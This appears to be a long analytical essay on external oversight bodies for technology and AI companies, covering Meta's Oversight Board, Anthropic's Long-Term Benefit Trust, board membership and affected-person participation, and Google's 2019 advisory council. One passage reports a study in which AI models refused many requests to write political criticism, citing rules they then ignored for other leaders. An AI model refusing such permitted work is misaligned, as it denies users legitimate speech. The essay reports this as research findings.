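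The board also makes policy recommendations to Meta. Meta may refuse them, but it must respond publicly, within 60 days according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. When Yoshino was interviewing for a seat, he kept asking whether the board's decisions were binding, because he didn't want to be a "heat shield" for Meta. He now believes the recommendations have had more effect than the binding rulings.

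Yoshino reasons that Meta was obviously wrong to leave up many of the posts the board orders down. In one case, a post used a picture of a curtain and a pun to encourage transgender people to kill themselves. Any reviewer who understood the post would have removed it under Meta's existing rules, so the ruling settled very little. The more useful question was whether Meta trained its moderators to recognise messages disguised this way, and the board could raise that only in a recommendation. Yoshino also credits the board with getting Meta to label manipulated media, after a case about an altered video of Joe Biden.

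Yoshino has an obvious interest in the board's reputation, but Klonick reports something similar from inside Meta. Senior people there who had tried to stop the board during planning told her years later that they had changed their minds, and the policy team likes having somebody else do the hard thinking. This is decent evidence that the board is useful to Meta, but weaker evidence that it constrains Meta, since a company can value advice that never requires it to give up anything important.

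### What the adoption rate leaves out

According to Meta's own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), the company had answered 326 of the board's recommendations by 31 December 2025. By the board's count, Meta has adopted roughly 75 percent of its recommendations in whole or in part. If that share holds for all 326, Meta adopted about 245 at least in part and did not adopt the other 80 or so.

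People tend to drop the figure's qualifications when they repeat it. Yoshino and Lemos write that Meta adopted the recommendations "either whole or in part", and Engadget writes that the company agreed to at least some changes. MediaPost writes only that Meta "implemented" them. A MediaPost reader could easily think that Meta did three quarters of everything the board asked, which nobody has shown.

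Even a precise count would give every recommendation the same weight. Turner's report describes one that led Meta to tell people more specifically when it had removed a post because a government said the post broke local law. Over a year, notification rates rose by 9 percent on Facebook and 16 percent on Instagram, and for posts restricted under local law they approached 100 percent. That is an improvement, and Meta deserves some credit for measuring it. But the change was presumably much easier for Meta than, say, keeping a fact-checking programme it wanted to end.

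As with the FDA's committees, the adoption rate can't show what Meta would have done without the board. Members may avoid making proposals they expect Meta to reject, which would raise the rate while making the board less useful. The rate also omits every decision on which Meta never asked for advice.

Adopting a recommendation also doesn't mean that the problem has gone away. Meta changed its labelling of AI-generated content in 2024, partly in response to the board. But in September 2026 the board called the company's deepfake rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate", as Bell (2026) reports in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes*. It would be more informative to publish the refused recommendations, Meta's reasons for each refusal, and some measure of what changed after it accepted others.

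### Who pays for the Oversight Board

Meta committed $130 million when the Oversight Board launched in 2020 and another $150 million in 2022, according to MediaPost. In 2024 it promised at least $30 million a year for three years. All of this money goes into an irrevocable trust, so Meta can't demand it back after a ruling it dislikes.

Meta could still reduce the Oversight Board's future funding. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*, which relies on unnamed sources, reports that the company cut the board's funding significantly in 2026, signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and told members it might then stop paying. The article also says that staff were expecting another round of layoffs and that Meta had been sending the board fewer cases and policy questions. One option in the negotiations was for the trust to create a new body to do similar work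 for other platforms.

On 28 May 2026, Meta's Oversight Board announced more funding from Meta. Carozza, the board's co-chair, writes in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that the money secures its operations through 2028 and that Meta has renewed its commitments to refer difficult cases and answer recommendations. According to MediaPost, Reuters put the amount at $13 million, less than half of one year's funding at the 2024 rate. Tolomia (2026), in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*, cites an Engadget report that Meta had transferred only half of the smaller portion of the 2028 money while talks about the board's future continued. The board had received more than $280 million from Meta in total.

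Meta's Oversight Board sharply criticised the company in April 2025 for ending fact-checking in the United States and loosening its rules on immigration and gender identity, and the board's budget fell the next year. Platformer attributes the cuts to Meta moving moderation work from people to automated systems and saving money for AI data centres. Outsiders can't tell whether this explanation is right or the cuts were punishment. The reason may not matter much for the board's independence, because members who see the budget fall after they criticise the company may conclude that criticism puts their funding at risk.

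So far the Oversight Board doesn't seem to have become more timid. When Meta began testing Community Notes, which lets users add context to posts, in 16 Latin American countries in September 2026, the board's co-chairs responded that month in its *Statement on Meta's Community Notes testing* (2026). They warned that the notes could not replace professional fact-checking, as The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports. In October the board issued another statement, *Protecting Election Integrity On Meta Platforms* (2026), about Meta's handling of the "No Kings" Instagram account and of Brazil's elections. The cuts are more likely to limit how much the board can do than what it is willing to say, since with fewer staff and fewer referrals it can still be as outspoken, but about a smaller part of what Meta does.

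### Decisions beyond the board's reach

The changes to Meta's content rules that Mark Zuckerberg announced in January 2025 showed the limits of the Oversight Board's remit. Meta made them without consulting the board, and a co-chair said they came as a surprise. The board could still rule on individual posts, but Meta had rewritten many of the rules that applied to billions of others.

The next month the Global Coalition for Tech Justice, which represents more than 250 advocates and organisations, called on all the members to resign. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest* quotes its letter, which said Meta had "abandoned any pretense of oversight" and the board had "no real power". On this view, members who stayed were helping Meta look accountable when it wasn't. The co-chairs replied that they were investigating the effects of the changes and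 would keep issuing binding decisions, as well as recommendations that Meta had to answer. In April 2025 their criticism of the changes was stronger.

Yoshino later argued that the board should be compared with the realistic alternative of having no board, and said he had seen no evidence that it has protected Meta from regulation. The coalition was right that the board had no say in the most important decision of its lifetime. But if the members had resigned, they would have given up their ability to issue rulings and their privileged position as critics for one burst of publicity. Staying was probably the better choice, as long as they were free to say publicly that Meta had bypassed them.

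A second limit on the remit is that the board cannot advise other companies unless Meta agrees to change the board's legal documents. A board that is supposed to be independent therefore needs its funder's permission to find other funders. The board would like to advise AI developers, and some have privately shown interest, according to Engadget. Carozza described the discussions in December 2025 as "really preliminary", and Tolomia reports that Meta had not moved forward. Meta had readily amended the documents before, for instance when the trust funded a new body to settle moderation disputes in Europe. But it may have good commercial reasons for its reluctance, because board members have spent years receiving confidential briefings on its systems and the AI developers are now its competitors.

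The board went ahead with research that needed no such permission. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, published in July 2026, the Oversight Board asked ten AI models from six companies to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders, among other things. The models refused 34 percent of these requests about countries that restrict political speech, and 14 percent of those about freer countries. The researchers sent the requests from Australia, where it is legal to criticise the king of Thailand. Sometimes a model cited a general policy against attacking named leaders, then wrote the same flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles. When the board asked for opinions instead of flyers and poems, it found no significant difference in refusals between the two groups of countries.

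The study used only seven questions, and the board acknowledges that it can't identify the cause, which could be biased training data, deliberate restrictions or both. One of the models was Meta's, and Bell notes that Meta had no role in the research. This counts in favour of the board's independence, though the Associated Press, in ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), called it a "quasi-independent body". The board recommended that developers disclose government requests that affect their models and tell users when a legal restriction has shaped an answer. None of the companies has a duty to respond to these recommendations, and outside Meta the board can speak but has almost none of its other powers.

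Meta once hoped that other platforms would join the board voluntarily. Yoshino told Frazier and Klonick that he approached contacts at other technology companies, but they repeatedly turned him down. They saw the board as controlled by Meta, worried about confidentiality, and didn't want to give a competitor the credit. He had not foreseen that publishing the board's opinions would also discourage companies from joining. People at other companies told him that they loved the opinions and used them freely, so they saw no reason to join.

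This is a standard public goods problem, in which few volunteer to pay for something everyone can use for free. Publishing opinions protects a board from its sponsor, but it also gives other companies little reason to contribute, which leaves the board dependent on that one sponsor. Keeping the opinions private would give companies a reason to pay, but outsiders could no longer check the board's work. A company that only reads the opinions doesn't get rulings on its own cases that it has promised to obey, but those are what companies are least keen to buy. Yoshino says that if the board were starting today, many platforms would fund it from the beginning, not just Meta. Otherwise he expects each company to need its own board, which he thinks "isn't great".

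Yoshino and Lemos include most of these lessons in their advice to AI developers. They recommend irrevocable funding, secure terms, members from many parts of the world, published decisions with reasons, a remit that can adapt, and giving the body control over its own membership. They also want a clear line between binding decisions and advice, with the company responding publicly to both. The Oversight Board's experience suggests that irrevocable funding is the weakest item on this list unless the money lasts a long time or comes from several sources.

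### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works through the directors it appoints, who run the company alongside the directors shareholders elect. The Trust doesn't review products or publish opinions.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) starts from a problem in company law. Shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors, so directors have strong reasons to favour them. Members of the public may suffer from a company's decisions but have no such powers. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. But the form only permits directors to consider the public, and Anthropic wanted most of its directors to answer to someone with no financial stake.

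Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. Their number was to grow to a majority of the board within four years. The original design had five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. The company's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and trustees elect their successors for one-year terms. The company must also notify the trust before taking certain major actions. Anthropic didn't expect the trustees to intervene in ordinary business. Its example of their role was making sure that the company's leaders have reasons to check future models for catastrophic risks, even if that means a competitor might launch first.

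Anthropic called its Long-Term Benefit Trust an experiment. Normally the trustees must agree to any change in the arrangement, but a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders can change it without their consent. The required majority rises as the trust gains power. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, also describes this override. There is a reasonable case for it, since a badly designed trust with permanent control of an AI company would be a serious problem. But it makes the trust's independence depend on who holds the stock and how large the majority has to be.

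*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the trust had the right to fill four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board. When Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, joined the board earlier that year, Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees were now a majority. One of those appointees resigned in May, and the trustees had not filled the seat by early October. That left three trust appointees among six directors, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaking ties. The trustees could still restore their majority by making an appointment, but it is odd that a body whose main job is to appoint directors left a decisive seat empty for months.

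Accounts differ on what else the trust can do. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, says the trust can stop company decisions. As loops reads it, the company's certificate of incorporation gave the trust advance notice of actions such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but the trust would have to rely on its directors to block them.

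Anthropic's 26 October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public created five classes of common stock, only one of them for sale, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A single special share would give the seven founders 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left.

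The independence that matters for oversight is independence from the people who run the company. On Mowshowitz's reading, those people can win a dispute with Anthropic's trust if the employees support them. If so, the trust protects Anthropic's mission from outside investors much better than it protects the public from Anthropic's own leaders. Protection from investors may still be valuable. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects the company to spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Ortutay (2026) reports law professor Stavros Gadinis's example of Twitter's directors, whose duties to shareholders made it hard to refuse Elon Musk's very high offer in 2022, even if they distrusted him. A public benefit charter is meant to prevent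 that situation.

Critics have complained for years that they can't check any of this properly. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had never shown publicly that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. On 7 October 2026 loops found that neither the trust agreement nor a related voting agreement was public, but thought Anthropic might release both with its share sale. loops also noted that the voting agreement might require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. Yoshino, who says he respects the company, calls the secrecy "really alarming" and fairly contrasts it with the Oversight Board's published charter. Trustees might need to keep their discussions of unreleased models private, but that doesn't justify hiding the rules on who can overrule them.

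Yoshino and Lemos also object to the one-year terms, and Frazier argues that such terms encourage trustees of a "long-term" body to think about the short term. The trustees decide on renewals themselves. If the company did, one-year terms would be a very effective way to control them. But Anthropic said in January 2026 that the trustees choose new members in consultation with the company. That consultation seems a bigger risk than the length of the term, because a polite objection from management could keep a candidate out without leaving a trace. Longer, staggered terms would still be an easy improvement.

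Mowshowitz complains instead that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its appointees Narasimhan and Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, have a lot of experience running large companies, but neither specializes in AI risk. Even determined directors may find their formal powers hard to use. Klonick recalls that OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and had to take him back after employees revolted. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, told Ortutay that the real test of Anthropic's structure will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

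A person harmed by one of Anthropic's models could not bring a case to the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust the way a Facebook user can appeal to the Oversight Board. The trust's purpose includes the interests of people affected by what Anthropic does. But *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes an account by lawyers in which the company and groups of large, long-standing stockholders have the right to enforce the trust, and the quoted text doesn't mention such a right for affected people.

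## Who should sit on the board: specialists, lawyers and affected people

A board can only raise problems that at least one of its members knows to look for. A board of software engineers, for example, would learn little from test results about suicidal patients, even with full access to them. Drukarch and Viktorova recommend a mix of technical experts, ethics professionals, community advocates and legal advisers. In a sensitive domain, the most valuable members are probably specialists in the field, lawyers, and people the tool affects, since the developer already employs plenty of technical experts.

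### Specialists

Specialists know how things go wrong in practice. A psychiatrist knows that sudden calm in a severely depressed patient can be a warning sign, while a developer who scores conversations by the user's mood might count it as a success. Specialists can also notice when a company has framed a question too narrowly. The AI researcher Joanna Bryson joined a Google advisory council in 2019 and expected to review the company's draft policy on face recognition. In *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, Bryson (2019) recalls wanting to ask whether the policy covered other ways of learning about people, such as their posture, the sound of their speech and laughter, and how they use a pen on a tablet.

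Expertise is narrow, though, and a company may not realise which discipline its board lacks. A board of psychiatrists might include nobody who has answered a helpline or studied how people come to depend on software. OpenAI's Expert Council, which consists mostly of researchers and clinicians, has to cover a product that people use for almost everything. In MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, the philosopher Patrick Lin complained that Google's council had only one philosopher, and compared this to a council on AI law with only one lawyer. A company can quickly check for gaps by listing the ways the tool could hurt someone and asking which member would recognise each of them.

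Specialists in the same field also disagree. In suicide prevention, for example, they dispute whether a crisis service should send the police to someone who refuses help. Some clinicians think an unwanted rescue is much better than a death, and others worry that people who fear the police will stop asking for help. A company that appoints one specialist gets one of these answers and can then present it as what the experts recommend. Appointing more specialists doesn't solve this if they all come from the same side. The board should include both sides of questions that are still open and publish dissents, but appointing a dissenter for balance on a question the evidence has settled would make the board worse.

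The people who know most about a new kind of tool have often worked for companies that make it, so a ban on all paid ties would exclude many of the best candidates. Other ties are less visible because no money changes hands. For example, an academic whose research depends on a company's data has a strong reason to stay on good terms with it. It seems reasonable to exclude anyone who has recently worked for the developer, to publish all other ties, including any amounts paid, and to keep members with ties in the minority. Members with a stake in a competitor or a large customer should sit out decisions that affect it.

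### Lawyers

A company's lawyers, whether in-house or outside, owe their duties to the company. If management asks them about a launch, they will normally estimate the company's risk of lawsuits and fines. Harm to people who are unlikely to sue, such as a man who never learns that a face recognition search picked him out, counts for little in that estimate. Lawyers are supposed to put their client first, so company counsel can explain the law to a board but shouldn't fill the seat meant for someone who speaks for people's rights.

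An independent lawyer, such as one who has represented patients or people wrongly arrested, knows what rights those people have, what evidence a court would want, and how companies have defended similar cases. Such a lawyer can tell the board, for example, that police need more than a face recognition match to arrest someone. But a lawyer's technical and clinical knowledge is limited, so the board would need someone else to advise on how similar two faces should be before the software reports a match.

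Legal privilege can keep a board from learning what it needs to know. It protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to seek or give legal advice, so courts and opponents can't normally demand them. Only the client can give it up. Suppose a developer suspects that its crisis chatbot sometimes gives dangerous advice and asks a law firm to arrange tests. The firm reports the results in a memo. The company can refuse to show the board the memo, because sharing it with outsiders might end the privilege and let people suing the company obtain it. If the lawyers find a way to extend the privilege to the board, members can read the memo but can't publish its contents.

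In US law, attorney-client privilege covers communications but not the underlying facts, so a failure rate doesn't become secret just because someone told a lawyer about it. But board members can't ask for facts if they don't know anyone ran the tests. The best protection is probably for the developer to test the product as routine engineering work and send the board the raw results on a fixed schedule, before any lawyer has a reason to get involved.

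Confidentiality agreements can cover much more than privilege does, including almost anything a member sees. A company rarely has to enforce one, because an academic who could lose a house in a lawsuit will tend to stay quiet even if the company's case is weak. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official in order to report a suspected violation of law. It doesn't protect someone who goes to a newspaper, and it may not protect someone who reports a product that is dangerous but legal.

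Board members should negotiate confidentiality terms before they sign. An independent lawyer can insist on a specific list of what is confidential, an end date, and a written right to warn of danger to life or to explain a resignation. The board also needs its own lawyer, paid from its own budget, because the company's lawyers can't advise both sides.

Human rights law gives the board a standard that the company can't rewrite, as the Oversight Board's practice shows. Companies can usually bend their own principles much more easily. The philosopher Evan Selinger told MIT Technology Review that academics and senior technology employees had described Google's AI principles to him as flexible enough never to threaten the company's growth strategy. In the same article, Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness recommended using international human rights law instead.

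A board applying human rights law to a camera that identifies people in a shopping street would check whether the scanning interferes with privacy, whether a clear law allows it, whether it serves a legitimate aim, and whether something less intrusive would work as well. These questions are useful because the company has to answer them in order and can't skip to the benefits. Human rights treaties bind states and mostly don't bind companies directly, but the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights ask companies to respect these rights anyway and to consult the groups their work may harm. A board that adopts this standard therefore has a reason to involve affected people too.

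### What affected people know

Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, gives an example from Model Cities, a US government programme to improve poor neighbourhoods. Planners in Denver saw that local shopkeepers charged residents high prices and concluded that the residents needed consumer education, but they had misunderstood why people shopped there. The residents pointed out that the shopkeepers also gave credit and advice, and often ran the only place nearby that would cash a welfare or salary cheque. Both sides agreed to create credit institutions in the neighbourhood instead.

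Somebody who has called a helpline in a crisis may know which scripted question makes callers hang up, but usually can't know how common the experience is or whether a proposed software change would fix it. A man arrested on a false match knows how the arrest affected him, but he doesn't know the system's error rate.

Companies describe involving affected people as consultation, participation or representation. Consultation means asking people for their views without promising to act on them, participation means that they take part in making the decision, and representation means that someone speaks for them with their authority. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, argues that representation is related to participation only if the people represented can authorise their representative. By that test, a patient whom a company picks for its board doesn't represent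 patients. The patient's views may still be very useful, but the company can't claim that patients have agreed to anything.

Using an AI system doesn't count as participating in its oversight. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing clinical trial protocols, distinguishes patients who help design or run research from those who are only its subjects. By the same reasoning, a company that studies millions of conversations learns about its users without giving them any say.

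### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein, a former chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, was frustrated that officials used the term "citizen participation" for almost anything. She sorted what they offered into eight rungs by how much power citizens had over the result. The last column applies her scheme to AI developers.

| Rung | What citizens get | A version at an AI developer |
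|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | A committee that officials use to win support | Patients lend their names to a product launch |
| 2. Therapy | Treatment for their supposed faults | Users who complain get a course on sensible chatbot use |
| 3. Informing | Information, with no way to reply | A web page explains the tool |
| 4. Consultation | A chance to give their views | A survey of patients |
| 5. Placation | A few seats, while officials still decide | Two patients on a board of twelve |
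| 6. Partnership | Shared decisions, under rules neither side can change alone | A patients' group and the developer agree on launch tests |
| 7. Delegated power | The dominant say over a particular programme | A patients' group decides when the tool may contact the police |
| 8. Citizen control | Full charge of the programme | Patients own and run the tool |

On Arnstein's eight-rung ladder of citizen participation, the first two rungs are non-participation, the next three tokenism, and the top three citizen power. Advisory boards appear on rungs one and five. On the lowest rung, officials educate and persuade citizens, when citizens should be educating and persuading officials. In one of her examples, a neighbourhood council signs a proposal for a $2 million-a-year service centre, then learns after it opens that the centre only refers people to the same queues across town. The members had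 no technical advisers of their own and didn't know what to ask.

Philadelphia's residents reached the partnership rung. They threatened to protest against the city's application for a Model Cities grant, then replaced its section on citizen participation with their own. Their organisation got five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and a contract worth more than $20,000 a month. The contract paid for organisers, planners and technicians, and paid citizen leaders $7 a meeting, or roughly $60 today. Only about 15 of the first 75 cities shared power significantly, and all but one of those did so because residents angrily demanded it. If AI developers behave like city halls, affected people will rarely get more than placation unless someone pressures the company.

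The ladder measures how much power people have, not how good the resulting decisions are. Arnstein acknowledges that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc, that a real ladder might have 150 rungs, and that community control can be costly, inefficient, and open to opportunists. Medicine adds another reason not to always aim for a higher rung, since most patients would presumably prefer that clinicians set the dose limits in a prescribing tool, even if they want a say on what the tool records about them. The right rung therefore depends on the question, and a developer could reasonably give patients delegated power over privacy (rung seven) but only consult them on pharmacology (rung four).

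### Who counts as affected

The usual argument for giving affected people a say is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it (Fung and Gray, *The All-Affected Principle*). The political scientist Robert Dahl applied the principle to governments, but many chapters in Fung and Gray's book extend it to companies and other organisations. This matters for AI because a developer can change the lives of people who have no vote in its country and have never been its customers.

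As Lagerspetz explains, *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (Goodin, 2007) raised the serious problem that often nobody can tell who a decision affects until it has been made. Suppose a hospital must choose between a chatbot that sorts patients by urgency and its existing telephone nurses. The chatbot would harm patients whose symptoms it misreads. Keeping the nurses would not change those patients' situation, but other patients would miss out on a quicker answer. If only people whose situation actually changes may take part in the decision, the hospital can't know who they are until it has already decided.

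The obvious repair is to include everyone whom any of the options could affect, but that group soon includes nearly everybody, because each further option brings in more people. The hospital could also have spent the money on a scanner, for example, or a charity could have spent it in another country. Goodin accepts this and concludes that ideally almost every person on earth would have "a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere". Lagerspetz replies that the principle is then useless for deciding whom to include, which was its original purpose.

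Including too many people can also hurt those with the most at stake. Lagerspetz imagines a vote among 1,000 people affected by a decision and a million who aren't. Goodin answers that the million have no reason to prefer either option, so their votes will be random and cancel out. But if the million voted by coin toss, one side would typically lead by about 1,000 votes, so a unanimous group of 1,000 would still lose about one time in six. And as Lagerspetz points out, real people also vote out of prejudice, by mistake, or because they dislike how others live.

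Goodin's problem is much less damaging for an advisory board than for an election. A board doesn't need a complete list of affected people, because its job is to find out what could go wrong and for whom. The developer can list the groups that each realistic option would help or harm, including the option of not building the tool, and look for members or witnesses from the groups with the most to lose. Once the tool is in use, complaints and incident reports will show whom the list missed. *The All Affected Principle*, by Angell and Huseby, discusses whether people with more at stake should get more voting weight, and a similar weighting seems right for allocating a handful of seats.

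It also helps to separate who decides from whom the decision-maker must hear. Valentini, in *Who Should Decide*, argues that no general principle settles who should decide, but that the all-affected principle often identifies something that matters to how a decision should be made. Fung and Gray list weaker forms of influence than a vote, such as a right to speak or a rule that decision-makers must review the effects on people's interests. They also suggest a modest use of the principle, as a reason to investigate when a decision is hurting people who had no way to influence it.

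### Survivors, children and passers-by

The board overseeing a chatbot that can recognise when a user describes violence at home should include at least two survivors of abuse, chosen partly because their experiences differ. One might want the chatbot to alert the police automatically, because she could never have made the call herself. Another might think that an officer at the door would have got her killed. Both may be right about their own lives, and a board with only one of them would miss the other's view. The best design may be to let each user choose what happens, but someone still has to set the default for people who don't choose. For that, the board needs specialists' evidence on how often alerts help and how often they lead to more violence.

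Children can't authorise a representative in the way adults can, and Lagerspetz limits his version of the all-affected principle to competent adults. Parents are the natural substitutes, but their interests can conflict with the child's. A teenager might tell a chatbot about being gay, or about being hit by a parent, and a board of parents may be too keen on a feature that reports such conversations to parents. Lagerspetz uses the term "surrogate representation" for speaking on behalf of people who can't choose their spokesperson. He thinks it may improve a decision morally, but doesn't count it as participation. A sensible board would include a children's advocate with no duty to parents or the company, and perhaps someone aged 18 or 19 who remembers being 14. It would also consult young people regularly.

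Passers-by scanned by a camera are the hardest group to involve. If a camera scans 100,000 people and wrongly flags one in 10,000, ten people may face a police stop, and nobody can identify them in advance. The rest may never know about the camera. A board could invite residents by lottery, as courts do for juries, but a random panel of twelve would probably include nobody from a small group with an unusually high error rate. It would be better to add seats for people from the groups the system misidentifies most in tests, and for someone who has been through a false match. The rest of the public will have to rely on a duty to examine the effects on them.

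### Evidence on the effects of involvement

Most of the evidence on including affected people comes from medical research, where patients have had a formal role for decades. In the best-known case, AIDS activists in the United States demanded a say in drug trials in the 1980s, and community advisory boards, which comment on matters such as recruitment and consent forms, later became a normal part of government-funded HIV trials. The boards' effects are hard to isolate because few trial sites lack one, so researchers rely heavily on what members and staff report. The harm from ignoring affected people is sometimes easier to see. In 2004, Cambodia's government stopped a planned trial of an HIV prevention drug among sex workers after a sex workers' organisation protested, partly over long-term care for any side effects. The women's objection was reasonable and the researchers could have dealt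 with it earlier, though a community board might not have saved the trial.

The best numbers come from *Impact of patient and public involvement on enrolment and retention* (Crocker, Ricci-Cabello and colleagues, 2018), which looked for every study comparing recruitment to clinical trials with and without help from patients or the public. It found 26 studies and combined 19 of them, covering 178,921 people, to estimate the effect on enrolment. In the seven randomised studies, involvement raised the odds of enrolling by 16 percent (95 percent confidence interval 1 to 34 percent). If 100 of every 1,000 patients would normally enrol, about 14 more would enrol with involvement, with a plausible range of one to 30. The effect is real but small, and it came almost entirely from patients or lay people helping to write or deliver information for participants.

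Across all 19 studies, the odds of enrolling were about three times as high when at least one of the people involved had lived experience of the condition (odds ratio 3.14), and barely higher when none did (1.07). The difference was statistically significant (P=0.02), but most of the studies were not randomised, and nearly all of the non-randomised ones had a serious risk of bias. The researchers also examined eleven characteristics. If none of them mattered and the tests were independent, there would still be roughly a one in five chance of at least one result this strong. The finding is a decent reason to prefer members with lived experience, though the true effect is probably much smaller than a tripling.

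Of the studies that Crocker and colleagues combined, the three on depression are the closest to the work of a board for mental health AI. In a British trial of remote care for depression, members of the public tested the information sheet in three rounds, and a randomised comparison of 1,364 people found no significant difference in enrolment. In San Francisco, a consumer advisory board discussed all the recruitment and study procedures for research on depression, anxiety and drinking in older people. That study also found no significant difference, though its design was very weak. In New York, researchers asked new mothers why they had refused to join a trial on postpartum depression, then rewrote their recruitment message. Enrolment rose significantly, but there was no control group. Three studies are too few to conclude much from. Still, a developer could cheaply copy the New York approach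 by asking people who abandoned a chatbot why they left, since a board of willing volunteers is unlikely to include them.

Choosing people from the right community doesn't guarantee success. In one study, churches enrolled significantly fewer African Americans with diabetes than the health system did. The researchers thought that people might not want their congregation to know about their illness. Yet the largest positive effect of all came from a study in which Catholic churches helped to design and deliver the recruitment of Mexican Americans at risk of diabetes. Both studies had a high risk of bias. But the explanation for the churches' poor recruitment in the first study is plausible, and it should worry anyone who plans to recruit board members with a mental illness through their employers or neighbours.

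Enrolment is also a distant proxy for what an AI board is meant to achieve. A board's work is much closer to choosing a trial's question or designing the trial, but Crocker and colleagues found no studies of how involving patients in those stages affects enrolment or retention. The results on retention were inconclusive, and none of those studies involved people with lived experience of the condition. They also did not measure whether patients' advice made a treatment safer. For a crisis chatbot, the relevant experiment would compare the number of dangerous replies from versions built with and without such advice.

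### Google's council of 2019

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) named eight members: an economist who studies privacy, a mathematician, two AI researchers (one of them Bryson), the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the diplomat William Burns, the drone company founder Dyan Gibbens, and Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. They were to meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an “AI council” to head off controversy* (2019), the council would report on whether projects broke Google's AI principles but couldn't veto a project.

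Critics immediately objected to two of the members. Gibbens's company worked on automation for defence, and thousands of Google employees had recently protested against a contract to analyse drone images for the US military, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s AI council faces blowback over a conservative member*. James drew far more anger because of her positions on transgender people, gay rights and immigration. On 30 March the privacy economist, Alessandro Acquisti, said he had declined his seat. Employees then started a petition against James, which nearly 2,500 Google employees signed, according to The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council* (2019). Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met.

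In their letter, which Gizmodo reproduced, the employees argued that James's views disqualified her and that appointing her presented those views as worthy of a place in Google's decisions. They also argued that AI does most harm to people who are already marginalised, so representatives of those people should be at the centre of such a body. This second argument would have been a good criticism of the council even without James. Google described none of the eight members as a lawyer or as someone who had been harmed by an AI system. Bryson reports that Google wanted a wide range of people but didn't mean any of them to represent a particular group.

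James (2019), in *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible*, saw the invitation as a sign that Google would treat a wide range of viewpoints fairly. She rejected the charge of bigotry, writing that as a child she had helped integrate an all-white school in Virginia and had faced violence for it. She also wrote that the Heritage Foundation depended on Google's search engine and YouTube to reach its audience, and was concerned about reports that Google suppressed conservatives. So she too could claim to speak for people affected by Google's technology. But being affected by search rankings doesn't give someone much insight into face recognition, which was the first item on the agenda.

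James probably could not have represented conservatives as a group either. One well-known person can't represent a whole political movement, just as one survivor can't represent all survivors. In a 2024 postscript, Bryson quotes an account of how conservatives and allies of Donald Trump attacked James's leadership of Heritage in 2020 and 2021.

Floridi thought Google had made a serious mistake in inviting James, but planned to stay and argue with her. Bryson also thought the council could do some good, and believes that disadvantaged communities in particular lost out when it closed. She may be right that the face recognition review would have been useful. She says the Google staff she spoke to were deeply worried about the technology, and the company had set aside a whole day to discuss it. But nobody can know whether Google would have taken the advice. A transgender member would also have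 had to spend that day with someone who had campaigned against laws protecting transgender people, so the discussion might not have been as frank as Google hoped.

No membership could have satisfied everyone. Removing James would have satisfied most of the petitioners but angered conservatives who already suspected Google of bias. Keeping her had the opposite effect. A conservative with a less hostile record on transgender people might have reduced the conflict, but probably wouldn't have ended it. The experts whom MIT Technology Review interviewed afterwards also wanted incompatible things. Lin wanted trained ethicists at the core. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, wanted paid review by communities and the insights of people with lived experience. Different members would not have satisfied the law and technology scholar Meg Leta Jones, who preferred to empower antagonists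 outside the company, or the writer Adam Greenfield, who was glad to see the "fig leaf" gone.

But Google could have avoided much of the trouble with a better process. It didn't publish its criteria for choosing members, so outsiders had to guess why James was there. Floridi hadn't known in advance who the other members would be, according to The Register, and Bryson admits she put off looking them up after Google sent the names. If Google had shown the proposed list to the candidates and to some of the employees who later signed the petition, it would probably have learned about the problem in private. It could then have changed the list or prepared to defend it publicly. Instead, it announced the council and then abandoned it under pressure, which made both decisions look careless.

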